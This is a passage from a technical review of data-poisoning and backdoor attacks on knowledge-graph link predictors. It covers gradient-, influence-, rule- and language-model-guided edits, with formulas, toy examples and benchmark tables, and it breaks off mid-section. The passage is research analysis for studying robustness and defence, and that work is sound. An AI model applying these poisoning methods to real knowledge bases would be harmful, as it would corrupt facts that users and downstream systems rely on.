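the head moves by this amount divided by a, and the tail by this amount divided by b. With g = 3, a = 2 and b = 20, the remaining gap is 1.94. The head moves by 0.97 and the tail by 0.10. With the head fixed, the tail would have moved by 3/21 = 0.14. An obscure piece of malware is therefore a poor lever for moving a well-documented mitigation, because most of the movement happens at the obscure end. A head with 200 facts would move the tail by 0.14, almost as much as a fixed one.

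Nonlinear operators matter most for a backdoor attack. In TransE, a shift in BusyBox's embedding moves every query that starts from BusyBox by the same vector, so an attacker who wants to change the mitigation queries will also disturb queries about vendors or licences. A neural network can respond strongly to one combination of anchor and relation and hardly at all to another, which makes a selective change possible. For such a network, the error bound is too loose to usefully predict the effect of a particular false triple. Xi and colleagues built each projection and intersection operator from four layers by default. If each layer could double distances, one operator could multiply an error by 16, and two in succession could multiply it by 256.

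## Experiments on single links: attacks guided by gradients and influence

Between 2019 and 2021, three research groups tested poisoning on real link predictors, in which training can change every vector. Each group trained a model on a clean graph and picked true facts from the test set as targets. They added or deleted a few training triples for each target, trained a new model with the same settings on the edited graph, and compared the targets' ranks before and after. The attacker has to damage the evidence from which the model infers a target, because the target itself isn't in the training data to be deleted.

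All three groups assume an attacker who can see the victim's graph and its trained embeddings, which is much more access than Xi and colleagues assume. Most of the attacks are degrading attacks. Each group also tried random edits for comparison, which is very important for interpreting the results because retraining a model changes some ranks even without an attack.

### Pushing an entity in a harmful direction

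Zhang and colleagues begin with one entity of the target fact, say the head, and ask which way its vector **e** should move to make the fact less plausible. If f is the model's plausibility score, the fastest way down is against the gradient, so the desired shift is

**ε*** = −ε · ∂f/∂**e**,

where ε sets the length of the step. The attack then gives every candidate edit a benefit score. For deleting an existing triple (e, r, t) the benefit is

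f(**e**, **r**, **t**) − λ₁ f(**e** + **ε***, **r**, **t**),

and for adding a new one it is

λ₂ f(**e** + **ε***, **r**, **t**) − λ₃ f(**e**, **r**, **t**),

with the λs as adjustable weights. The best triple to delete fits the entity well where it is now and badly where the attacker wants it. The best triple to add does the reverse.

In the toy space, BusyBox sits at (1, 2) and Mirai at (3.5, 1). "Targeted by" moves BusyBox to (4, 1), half a unit to the right of Mirai, so the harmful direction is further right. A step of length 1 in that direction would take BusyBox to (2, 2). Let f be minus the distance and all the weights 1. A triple that implies the position (0.8, 2) for BusyBox scores −0.2 now and −1.2 after the shift, so deleting it has a benefit of 1. A triple that implies (2, 2) scores −1 now and 0 after the shift, so deleting it has a benefit of −1. The attacker keeps this triple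 because it already pulls BusyBox in the harmful direction.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen test facts from each of two graphs, WN18 (taken from WordNet) and FB15k, and made the edits for all 100 at once. The table gives their results for TransE.

| Graph (clean MRR) | Edits per target fact | MRR after random edits | MRR after chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 (0.39) | 1 direct deletion | 0.36 | 0.11 |
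| WN18 (0.39) | 6 direct additions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18 (0.39) | 5 indirect deletions | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| WN18 (0.39) | 20 indirect additions | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| FB15k (0.26) | 4 direct deletions | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| FB15k (0.26) | 8 direct additions | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k (0.26) | 20 indirect deletions | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| FB15k (0.26) | 60 indirect additions | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A single well-chosen deletion per fact did the most damage on WN18, while a random deletion did very little. Additions were weaker. Six chosen additions lowered MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.21, and six random ones achieved half that drop, lowering it to 0.30. Extra edits brought diminishing returns because the method picks the most effective triples first. The search takes little compute. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, it took 0.13 seconds per target for direct deletions and 3.36 seconds for direct additions, although the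 second figure depends on considering only a random sample of the possible triples.

The most extreme result came from RESCAL, a model that gives each relation a full matrix. Deleting one triple per target fact cut its MRR on WN18 from 0.41 to 0.02. A known flaw in WN18 may have contributed. Many of its test facts also appear in the training set in reverse (a car has a wheel as a part, and a wheel is part of a car), so the deleted triple can be a restatement of the target. Researchers created WN18RR, a later version of the graph, to remove such pairs.

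The attacks did less damage on FB15k, despite larger budgets. Adding eight chosen triples per fact harmed TransE's MRR no more than adding eight random ones, though it lowered Hits@10 further, to 0.42 compared with 0.46. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to the higher average degree of FB15k's entities, which is consistent with genuine triples diluting the effect of a false one.

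### Attacking through a neighbour

Direct edits are next to the target fact, where a curator would look first, so Zhang and colleagues also designed an indirect attack. It edits facts about a "proxy" entity K hops away from the target's entity and relies on training to propagate the resulting shift in embeddings back along the path. To find such edits, a defender would have to check every entity within K hops, and the number of entities grows exponentially with K.

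The attack plans backwards from the target. It first works out the desired shift of the target's entity, then the shift of the next entity on the path that would do most to favour this displaced position over the original one, and so on until it reaches the proxy. It scores the possible edits there with the two benefit formulas and subtracts a penalty of roughly

λ log(average degree + maximum degree),

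where both degrees refer to the entities along the path. The average accounts for dilution at each step. The maximum rules out paths with a single well-connected entity that would absorb the whole shift.

The experiments tested only K = 1, so every edit involved an immediate neighbour of the target's entity. When K = 1, the sum and the maximum in the published formula contain no entities, and it is unclear how the researchers handled this case. The results are therefore poor evidence of whether the degree penalty works, and they provide no evidence about longer paths.

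Even at one hop, the effects were small for the number of edits. Adding 20 false triples per fact, 2,000 in total or 1.4% of WN18's training set, lowered TransE's MRR by 0.07. Deleting five triples per fact lowered it by 0.04. Random indirect edits raised it by 0.03 and 0.05. Random edits should not improve a model, so these rises are probably noise from retraining and from measuring only 100 facts. That noise is about as large as some of the effects.

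One pattern suggests that the effect is real. Zhang and colleagues tested indirect additions and deletions on three models and two graphs, which makes 12 combinations. In all 12, the MRR after the attack was lower than both the clean value and the value after random edits. The combinations share the same target facts, so they aren't independent, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce the same result every time. Indirect edits one hop away probably do some harm, but these experiments can't establish how much.

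### Estimating the effect of an edit without retraining

Trying every possible edit and retraining after each would be the surest way to find the most harmful one, but this is infeasible for additions. YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,170 entities and 37 relations, allows about 4.5 million additions for one target even if they must all share its tail. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) presented a shortcut called CRIAGE in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*.

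CRIAGE considers only edits that share the target's tail, and it assumes that only the tail's vector moves. The researchers applied it to DistMult and to ConvE, a model that combines head and relation in a convolutional network. In both, the score of a triple is the dot product of the tail's vector with a vector **z** computed from the head and relation. Let **z**′ be this vector for the false triple, and φ the probability of truth that the model gave the false triple before the attack. A first-order Taylor expansion of the loss gradient then puts the shift of the tail at

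(1 − φ) (**H** + φ(1 − φ)**z**′**z**′ᵀ)⁻¹ **z**′.

**H** is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures how strongly the existing facts keep the tail's embedding from moving. The dot product of the embedding's shift with the target's **z** gives the change in the target's score.

In a one-dimensional example, the tail's vector is 1 and the target's z is 2, so the target scores 2. A false triple with z′ = −2 scores −2, and φ is about 0.12. If H is 4, the estimated shift in the tail's vector is −0.40, and the target's score drops to 1.20. If H is 40, as it might be for an entity with ten times as much evidence, the score drops only to 1.91. A false triple that the model already scored highly would have φ close to 1 and would hardly shift the vector.

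Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimate against real retraining on two tiny graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104 entities). They ranked the possible edits for ten random targets by true effect and by estimated effect. The rank correlation was 0.94 to 0.95 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship, whereas ranking the edits by the model's own confidence in them gave about zero. The approximation is therefore good on graphs small enough for this kind of check. But the check used vectors with only ten dimensions, and the graphs that CRIAGE goes on to attack are hundreds of times larger.

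For deletions, CRIAGE can check each triple that shares the tail. For additions, it first uses gradients to find the **z**′ that would do the most damage, whether or not any triple has this vector. A second network, trained to invert the embedding, then converts the vector into an actual head and relation. When given the vector of a real triple from the test set, this decoder recovered the correct head and relation in 89.5% to 98.0% of cases.

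The main attack adds one false triple per target. In the table, "close calls" are the 100 facts that the model ranked first by the smallest margins, so their Hits@1 is 100% before the attack. The attack columns show results for the strongest version of CRIAGE.

| Graph | Model | All test facts: clean | Random | Attack | Close calls: random | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10 | DistMult | 37.0% | 34.9% | 26.9% | 87.6% | 49.3% |
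| YAGO3-10 | ConvE | 41.2% | 38.4% | 31.9% | 83.0% | 54.8% |
| WN18 | DistMult | 93.1% | 91.1% | 77.9% | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| WN18 | ConvE | 93.3% | 90.1% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 78.4% |

Across all test facts, WN18 lost more than YAGO3-10, as expected from the lower degrees of its entities. Among facts where the correct answer scored only slightly above the runner-up, YAGO3-10 lost more, about half of its correct answers. How easily an attack can change a correct answer evidently depends on both the answer's lead over the runner-up and the amount of evidence supporting it.

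The strongest version of the attack either lowers the score of the true fact or raises the score of the false fact ranked just behind it, depending on the target. Raising the false fact's score usually worked better. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of existing evidence about a fake fact, which leaves the attack little to overcome. This suggests that backdoor attacks could also work, but a backdoor attacker wants to promote a particular wrong answer, and this attack promotes whichever one was already closest.

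The false triples are often absurd. To weaken the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, CRIAGE added a triple stating that Gmina Krzeszyce, a Polish district, has the gender Amsterdam. Against the prediction that Princess Henriette had a child called Violante Bavaria, it proposed a triple stating that Al Jazira Club plays for Violante Bavaria. The researchers observe that most of these edits are meant to change the apparent type of the tail. A simple rule about which types a relation may join would reject such triples, so the table shows the losses an attacker could cause in a graph without such a rule.

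### Finding the triples behind a prediction

In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), the attacker uses tools originally developed to explain a model's predictions. If a tool identifies the training triple that contributed most to a prediction, that triple is an obvious one to delete. The attacker may make only one edit per target, and the edited triple must contain the target's head or tail.

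Influence functions are the most principled of these tools. Let **g**(x) be the gradient of the loss on triple x, which is the direction in which x pulls the model's parameters. The influence of x on a target is

**g**(target) · **H**⁻¹ **g**(x),

where **H** is now the Hessian over all the parameters and its inverse converts a pull into a displacement. Inverting so large a matrix is impractical. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate the product **H**⁻¹**g**(target) from samples of the training data, which costs a full pass through that data for each target.

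Gradient similarity leaves out **H** and compares the two gradients by their dot product, distance or angle. Two triples that move the parameters in the same direction presumably support each other.

The simplest method doesn't analyse the training process. The attacker just deletes the target's nearest neighbour, the triple most similar to it. For DistMult, the attacker can represent each triple by the list of products that the model adds up to score it. If the target's products are (2, 0.5), a triple with products (0.5, 2) has the same score of 2.5, but its cosine similarity to the target is only 0.47. A triple with products (4, 1) points in exactly the same direction as the target, so its cosine similarity is 1.

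To add a false triple, the attacker starts from the same influential triple. If (Mirai, spreads through, Telnet) contributed most to the prediction (Mirai, mitigated by, credential reset), the attacker keeps "Mirai" and "spreads through" and replaces Telnet with the entity whose vector is least similar to Telnet's. The false triple should counteract the genuine one, but the genuine one remains in the training data, which puts additions at a disadvantage.

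Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four models on WN18RR and FB15k-237. For each combination of model and dataset, they drew 100 targets from the test facts that the model ranked first, so MRR starts at 1.00 throughout. The "chosen" columns below show the best result among their seven variants, and the "random" columns show the result of a random edit that also involves the target's head or tail.

| Graph | Model | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
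|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

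Deleting one triple per fact was enough to move most correct answers out of first place for three of the models on WN18RR, even though this dataset lacks the reversed copies found in WN18. Entities in WN18RR have few triples, so each prediction depends on little evidence. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) also reports larger losses on WN18RR than on FB15k-237, for attacks on the whole graph, and suggests the same explanation.

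The TransE figures for WN18RR are less reliable because TransE ranked only 15 test facts first, so a single fact can change MRR by up to 0.07. Chosen additions were no better than random ones here, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to the relations involved. In 13 of the 15 cases, the influential triple has the same relation as the target, usually a hierarchical one such as "has part". Replacing one entity in such a triple still leaves a hierarchy that TransE can use.

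The faster methods did as well as influence functions, which took about 4,750 seconds to find the 100 triples to delete for DistMult on either WN18RR or FB15k-237. Gradient similarity took 7 to 9 seconds on WN18RR and 109 to 141 on FB15k-237. Choosing nearest neighbours by distance took less than a tenth of a second and lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.25, against 0.28 for influence functions. ConvE was the exception. Deleting nearest neighbours left its MRR on WN18RR at 0.84 to 0.88, no better than random deletion, probably because ConvE's deeper network makes comparing triples this way less informative. An attacker who already has the embeddings therefore needs very little computing power, at least against the shallower models.

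The older attacks mostly did poorly in the same test. Zhang and colleagues' deletion was the best against TransE on WN18RR, with an MRR of 0.54, but it was no better than chance against DistMult and ComplEx. This seems inconsistent with their own result for RESCAL, a model from the same multiplicative family. The reversed copies in WN18 could explain the difference, since almost any method can easily find a near-copy of the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues also had to rebuild the attack because no public code existed. CRIAGE's deletions lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.73 on WN18RR, but its additions had almost no effect (0.98).

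### How much damage comes from retraining alone

The drops in MRR that Bhardwaj and colleagues report on FB15k-237 probably overstate the effect of their deletions. MRR fell by 37% to 47% after the best deletions, but it also fell to between 0.63 and 0.75 when they deleted one triple per target at random from anywhere in the graph. Those random deletions removed only 100 of 272,115 triples, and most of the 100 had nothing to do with the targets, so they can hardly have caused such a drop.

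A likelier cause is the way the targets were picked. All of them ranked first in the first training run, some by luck, and some of the lucky ones would rank lower in a second run with or without an attack. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) measured this instability in *Link Prediction or Perdition* by training models repeatedly on unedited graphs. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs with different random seeds gave the same top answer to about 60% of the queries or fewer, though TransE runs agreed on 80% or more. Shuffling only the order of the training triples was enough to cause this. MRR over a whole test set usually changed by only a few thousandths because gains and losses cancel, but targets that start at rank 1 have no gains to offset their losses. The 60% figure includes queries that the models got wrong, so it doesn't translate directly into an expected MRR for Bhardwaj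 and colleagues' targets.

Random deletion from anywhere in the graph is a fairer baseline for measuring the attacks. Compared with that baseline, the best deletion attack on FB15k-237 lowers MRR by a further 0.09 to 0.12, depending on the model. On WN18RR, the further drop is 0.68 to 0.82 for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. Adversarial additions on FB15k-237 have little more effect than random ones. The seven variants left ConvE with MRRs from 0.58 to 0.62, compared with 0.61 after a random addition near the target, and choosing the best of the seven after seeing the results overstates the attack's effect.

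In a later replication, *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) deleted one triple for each of 50 top-ranked facts, using ComplEx on FB15k-237. MRR fell to 0.89 with Zhang and colleagues' method and to 0.973 with CRIAGE. Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured 0.62 for Zhang and colleagues' method on the same model and graph. The two results for this method differ by 0.27, more than twice the net effect of any deletion on this graph, so the set-up matters a great deal and MRRs from different papers can't be compared directly. Lonardi and colleagues also criticise using MRR alone, because it gives so much weight to the top ranks. They recommend reporting the average change in rank beside it, but a single fact can dominate that average. For CRIAGE, one fact accounted for most of the average change of 0.14 places.

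### From single links to chained queries

An edit that is direct for a single link may involve no entity named in a two-hop query. The question "What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox?" names only BusyBox. An attacker who wants to weaken the link (Mirai, mitigated by, credential reset) can delete another triple about Mirai. For that link, the deletion is a direct edit, the kind that worked so well on WordNet, yet the deleted triple contains no entity that appears in the question. The weak results for indirect edits therefore don't show that multi-hop queries are safe from edits to facts they don't mention.

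The prediction of a single link can also depend on a chain of links. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used CRIAGE to find the most influential triple behind each prediction on YAGO3-10. That triple was often the second link of a two-step path. The models predicted a person's child from the spouse's child, and a person's place of birth from the location of an organisation the person was affiliated with. Deleting the fact that the spouse has a certain child weakens the prediction that the person has the same child.

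How much a damaged link predictor harms CQD's answers depends on the individual ranks behind the averages. After the best deletion against ComplEx on WN18RR, 19% of the targets still ranked first and MRR was 0.28. The other 81% must have had an average reciprocal rank of 0.11, equivalent to rank 9. If the damaged link is the first hop, a beam of 4 would lose many of the correct intermediate entities, while a beam of 256 would probably keep most of them. On FB15k-237 the same calculation gives a rank of about 4, so even a narrow beam would often keep the correct entity. A wider beam doesn't help if the damaged link is the second hop, because the ranking of the final answers depends directly on that link. CQD also multiplies scores, so the size of the drop in scores matters too, but none of these experiments reports it.

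Nobody in these studies ran a chained query, so the calculation is only a prediction. The models they attacked learn from single triples, so the experiments leave out the damage a false edge does when a model trains on whole queries. The attackers also worked from the victim's own embeddings, and it is unknown whether they would succeed with a surrogate graph. Finally, Zhang and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues report ranks only for the targets, but an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would need to know what happened to all the other facts.

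## Experiments on single links: attacks guided by logical patterns and language models

Embedding models predict missing facts by learning regularities in a graph, and an attacker can build false triples around those regularities without calculating the influence of each training triple. For example, people usually have the nationality of the country where they were born, so a false birthplace can lead a model to infer a false nationality.

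### How a false triple completes a pattern

*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) bases its attacks on three logical patterns. A relation is symmetric if (x, r, y) implies (y, r, x), as with "married to". Two relations are inverses if each implies the other with the entities swapped, as with "owns" and "owned by". In a composition, two relations in a row imply a third. For example, (x, born in, z) and (z, located in, y) imply (x, nationality, y).

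In TransE, these patterns become sums of relation vectors. If a graph records the birthplace, its country and the nationality of many people, training pulls the sum of "born in" and "located in" towards "nationality", because both routes have to lead from the person to the same country. The vectors of two inverse relations sum to roughly zero. A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so its vector shrinks towards zero. DistMult uses element-wise products instead of sums, so the product of "born in" and "located in" approximates "nationality", and the vectors of inverse relations multiply to about 1 in each dimension.

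In a two-dimensional toy example, TransE represents "born in" as the displacement (2, 0), "located in" as (0, 3) and "nationality" as their sum, (2, 3). Maria is at (1, 1), Athens at (3, 1) and Greece at (3, 4). The graph lists Athens as Maria's birthplace but doesn't list her nationality. TransE correctly infers Greece, since (1, 1) + (2, 3) = (3, 4). Rome is at (7, 1) and Italy at (7, 4). An attacker adds (Maria, born in, Rome), which would place Maria at (5, 1).

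If only Maria's vector can move and Athens is her only genuine fact, the false birthplace moves her to (3, 1). The query point for her nationality moves to (5, 4), halfway between Greece and Italy, and a second false birthplace close to Rome would move it closer to Italy. If Maria has three genuine facts, one false birthplace moves the query point only to (4, 4), which is still closer to Greece. The false triple doesn't mention nationality, and the attacker needn't add (Rome, located in, Italy), because this true triple is already in the graph. The same edit would also push the answer to a two-hop query for the country of Maria's birthplace toward Italy. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) describes attacks on chained queries.

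### Raising a decoy to lower the true fact

Bhardwaj and colleagues, who also ran the attribution experiments, start each attack by choosing a decoy, a false fact that competes with the target for the top rank. They then add triples that imply the decoy. They can't add the decoy itself, because the usual filtered ranking would then leave it out, but a real attacker doesn't have this restriction.

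Suppose the target is (BusyBox, targeted by, Mirai) and the decoy is (BusyBox, targeted by, Conficker), where Conficker is a worm that infects Windows computers. The symmetry attack adds the reversed decoy, (Conficker, targeted by, BusyBox). This is nonsense, but DistMult must give it the same score as the decoy, so training on either one raises both scores. The inversion attack needs an inverse of "targeted by", and the composition attack needs two relations that combine into it. The attacker finds these by comparing the trained relation vectors. The comparison always returns a best match, even if the graph contains no true inverse.

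The researchers tried three ways of choosing the decoy: the false fact ranked just below the target, the entity least similar to the correct one, and a "soft truth" score. This score measures how far the model already accepts the rule "if the premise holds, so does the decoy". It is

1 − a + ab,

where a is the model's confidence in the premise and b its confidence in the decoy, both between 0 and 1. The attacker picks the decoy with the lowest score, where the model violates the pattern most. For a symmetry attack on DistMult, a and b are always equal, and 1 − a + a² is smallest at a = 0.5. The attack therefore chooses the decoys about which DistMult is least certain.

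The attacker can see the model and its embeddings but can only add triples. The targets are all the test facts that the clean model ranked in the top ten, numbering between 1,195 and 1,369 on WN18RR and between 3,342 and 5,359 on FB15k-237. Each target has two decoys, one for each end. Symmetry and inversion attacks add one triple per decoy, and composition attacks add two. A symmetry attack can therefore enlarge WN18RR's training set by about 3%, which is far more than the 100 edits in the attribution experiments. The table gives MRR on WN18RR, using the best of the three decoy choices for each pattern.

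| Model | Clean | Random additions near the targets | Zhang and colleagues' additions | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Symmetry attacks did by far the most damage to the three multiplicative models, reducing the share of targets that DistMult ranked first from 85% to 32%. The effect was smaller on FB15k-237, where symmetry attacks lowered MRR from 0.61 to 0.46 for DistMult and to 0.51 for ComplEx and ConvE, while random additions lowered ComplEx to 0.54 and ConvE to 0.56. The new attacks tie with Zhang and colleagues' method in rounded MRR for TransE on WN18RR and ComplEx on FB15k-237, although Bhardwaj and colleagues write that their attacks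 beat the older ones in every case.

Inversion attacks had little to exploit, because neither dataset contains inverse relations. On WN18, which contains them, inversion was the most effective pattern against ComplEx.

Composition attacks made TransE better at predicting the targets on WN18RR, raising its MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53. The decoys also rose in the ranking, and the researchers suggest that the added patterns improved the model's predictions in general. TransE was a poor model of this graph before the attacks, ranking only 3% of the targets first. Many WordNet relations are symmetric, and if a relation's vector is close to zero, the entity nearest to the query point is the head itself, which would keep the correct answer out of first place.

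### Weakening the rules of a whole graph

The decoy attacks supply false premises for patterns the model has already learned. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* describes a more general approach, in which the attacker tries to stop the model from learning true rules or to make it learn false ones. The attacker can see the graph but not the model or the test facts.

The attack begins with NCRL, a neural program that extracts rules from a graph and gives each a confidence value. To choose deletions, the attacker takes the 50 rules with the highest confidence for each relation and finds triples in the graph that are conclusions of those rules. The attacker scores each triple by combining the rules' confidence values, for example by taking their mean or maximum, and deletes the triples with the highest scores. If the graph contains Maria's birthplace, its country and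 her nationality, this method would delete her nationality. The premises stay, but the model has one fewer example from which to learn that they lead to that conclusion.

The attacker chooses additions by taking the ten least trusted rules for each relation and corrupting them further, replacing one relation in the premise. The replacement often occurs with the original relation at the same entities, so the false rule still applies to many cases. In the paper's example, a rule that people were born in the country where they studied generates false birthplaces. Teaching a model such a rule means shifting relation vectors, which takes a large budget of edits. The researchers tested budgets of 5% to 25% of the training set. At 10%, the attacker edits about 27,200 triples in FB15k-237 or 8,700 in WN18RR. The next table gives Hits@10 on WN18RR at this budget, in per cent.

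| Model | Clean | Random deletion | Rule-guided deletion | Random addition | Rule-guided addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| ComplEx | 55.8 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| R-GCN | 42.5 | 38.9 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| CompGCN | 53.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
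| NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 43.7 |

R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector from those of its neighbours. They held up best against rule-guided additions, but R-GCN lost accuracy quickly as the number of deletions grew. RNNLogic and NCRL make predictions with explicit rules, and the additions hurt both badly. The test may overstate NCRL's weakness to additions because the attack's rules also came from NCRL.

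For the other five models, random deletion caused more than half as much loss on WN18RR as rule-guided deletion. On FB15k-237 the rules helped even less. Random deletion lowered TransE's Hits@10 from 48.2% to 45.4%, and rule-guided deletion lowered it to 44.8%. Rule-guided additions reduced DistMult's MRR on WN18RR from 0.393 to 0.244 and ComplEx's from 0.449 to 0.333. Hits@10 understates this damage because many correct answers fell from the top of the list but stayed in the top ten.

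These results depend on the quality of the rules. When the researchers used RNNLogic's rules instead of NCRL's, the deletions left TransE's Hits@10 on WN18RR at 46.9%, doing less harm than random deletions. When they corrupted rules with random relations, DistMult's MRR stayed at 0.399, slightly above its clean value. The drop to 0.244 came entirely from choosing replacement relations that fit the same entities.

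### A language model that selects and explains the edits

The rule-guided attacker does not use the meaning of the names in the graph. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives this information to a large language model, which chooses one triple to delete or add for each target and explains the choice. This attacker needs the graph and descriptions of its entities but has no access to the victim's embeddings. The targets are test facts that all four victim models ranked first.

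For a deletion, the candidates are the training triples that share an entity with the target. An entity in a dense graph has too many of these to fit in a prompt, so a filter built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B keeps only those most similar to the target. The researchers trained this filter to judge whether triples are true and fed it information about entities several links away. A second model, Qwen3-8B, then picks one of the remaining candidates in a multiple-choice question. For an addition, the attacker takes an influential triple and replaces one of its entities. Qwen3-8B chooses the replacement from a list of well-connected entities two or three links from the target.

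Li and colleagues compared their deletions with those of three other methods under the same budget. AnyBURL is a rule-learning program that an attacker can use to find the triple that best supports a prediction. PLM-Attack selects triples with a pretrained language model. Influence functions are the gradient-based method from the attribution experiments. The table gives MRR after one deletion per target.

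| Graph | Model | Random | Influence functions | AnyBURL | PLM-Attack | LLMAtKGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
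| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The language model was clearly the most effective attacker against the three multiplicative models on WN18RR. On FB15k-237 it performed similarly to the other methods, and against DistMult it barely beat random deletion. Additions again did less damage. On WN18RR they left MRR between 0.81 and 0.92. On FB15k-237 the language model's additions were clearly more damaging than random ones against TransE (0.65 compared with 0.74), slightly more damaging against ConvE (0.61 compared with 0.66), and no clear improvement against the other models.

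One example suggests why deletions succeed on WN18RR. In the target triple, "feverish" is a derivationally related form of "pyrexia", and the training set also contains the reversed triple. The filter ranked the reversed triple first, and the language model chose it. The creators of WN18RR removed pairs of inverse relations but left such mirrored pairs within a single symmetric relation. These pairs also help to explain the earlier attribution results. DistMult's products are identical for a triple and its reverse, so a nearest-neighbour attack finds the reversed triple immediately. On such targets, simply deleting the reversed triple might work as well as using a language model.

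The prompt that Li and colleagues print also steers the model towards this answer, since the reasoning in its worked example supports deleting a reversed triple, although the example then gives the number of a different option as its answer. The results also depend on the choice of prompt. The WN18RR figures for TransE come from a prompt with entity descriptions, and those for the other models come from a prompt without them. Without the descriptions, TransE's MRR was 0.73, the same as after random deletion.

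The explanations are readable but not always correct. In the "pyrexia" case, the language model took the statement that pyrexia is a kind of symptom to mean the reverse and suspected an error in the graph. Li and colleagues support the explanations with case studies but don't measure whether the explanations identify what changed in the victim model.

### Choosing triples by the model's confidence

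Two 2026 papers from the Data Science Group at Paderborn University examine a simpler signal, the plausibility scores that a link predictor gives to its own training triples. A public prediction service might reveal these scores even if it does not release its embeddings.

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues trained a surrogate model, in place of a real prediction service, to score the training triples. They sorted the triples by score and divided them into ten equal bins. They then drew triples at random from one bin and replaced the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative, so every edit removed a true triple and added a false one. They repeated this for each bin with eight models, five graphs and six random seeds, at budgets of 2%, 4% and 6% of the training set. The table shows the range of losses across the eight models, as a percentage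 of clean MRR.

| Graph | Random, 2% | Worst bin, 2% | Random, 6% | Worst bin, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 1.7–4.9 | 4.7–10.5 | 5.9–11.7 | 8.5–20.6 |
| UMLS (medical terms) | 2.7–6.2 | 4.7–7.8 | 9.1–15.9 | 6.3–19.0 |
| FB15k-237 | 1.0–4.4 | 2.9–12.9 | 4.4–9.3 | 4.9–12.4 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 0.1–4.9 | 3.2–14.4 | 2.9–11.5 | 9.0–15.0 |
| WN18RR | 1.3–5.7 | 0.5–37.7 | 6.9–30.9 | 13.0–44.5 |

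The worst bin did more damage than random replacement in 115 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget, but picking the worst of ten bins after seeing the results favours the attack. If the scores carried no information, the worst bin would still beat a single random baseline in about 109 cases. The position of the harmful bins is more convincing evidence. On the three denser graphs (Kinship, UMLS and FB15k-237), the statistically significant losses clustered among triples with fairly high scores, though less often in the very highest bin. On the two sparser graphs they shifted towards low scores.

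Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model can do without the highest-scoring triples because many other facts support them. In a dense graph, the model hardly relies on the lowest-scoring triples. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring triple may be one of the few facts about an entity, so replacing it does more harm.

Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, refine the signal by comparing each triple's score with those of its competitors, because raw scores vary from one relation to another. For the triple (BusyBox, targeted by, Mirai), they take all the entities that are not known answers to (BusyBox, targeted by, ?) and find the score that 99% of them don't exceed. The triple's separation margin is its own score minus this threshold. If Mirai scores 5 and the threshold is 3, the margin is 2. The researchers then deleted or added triples from five regions of the margin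 distribution, using budgets from 2% to 10%, across six models and seven graphs.

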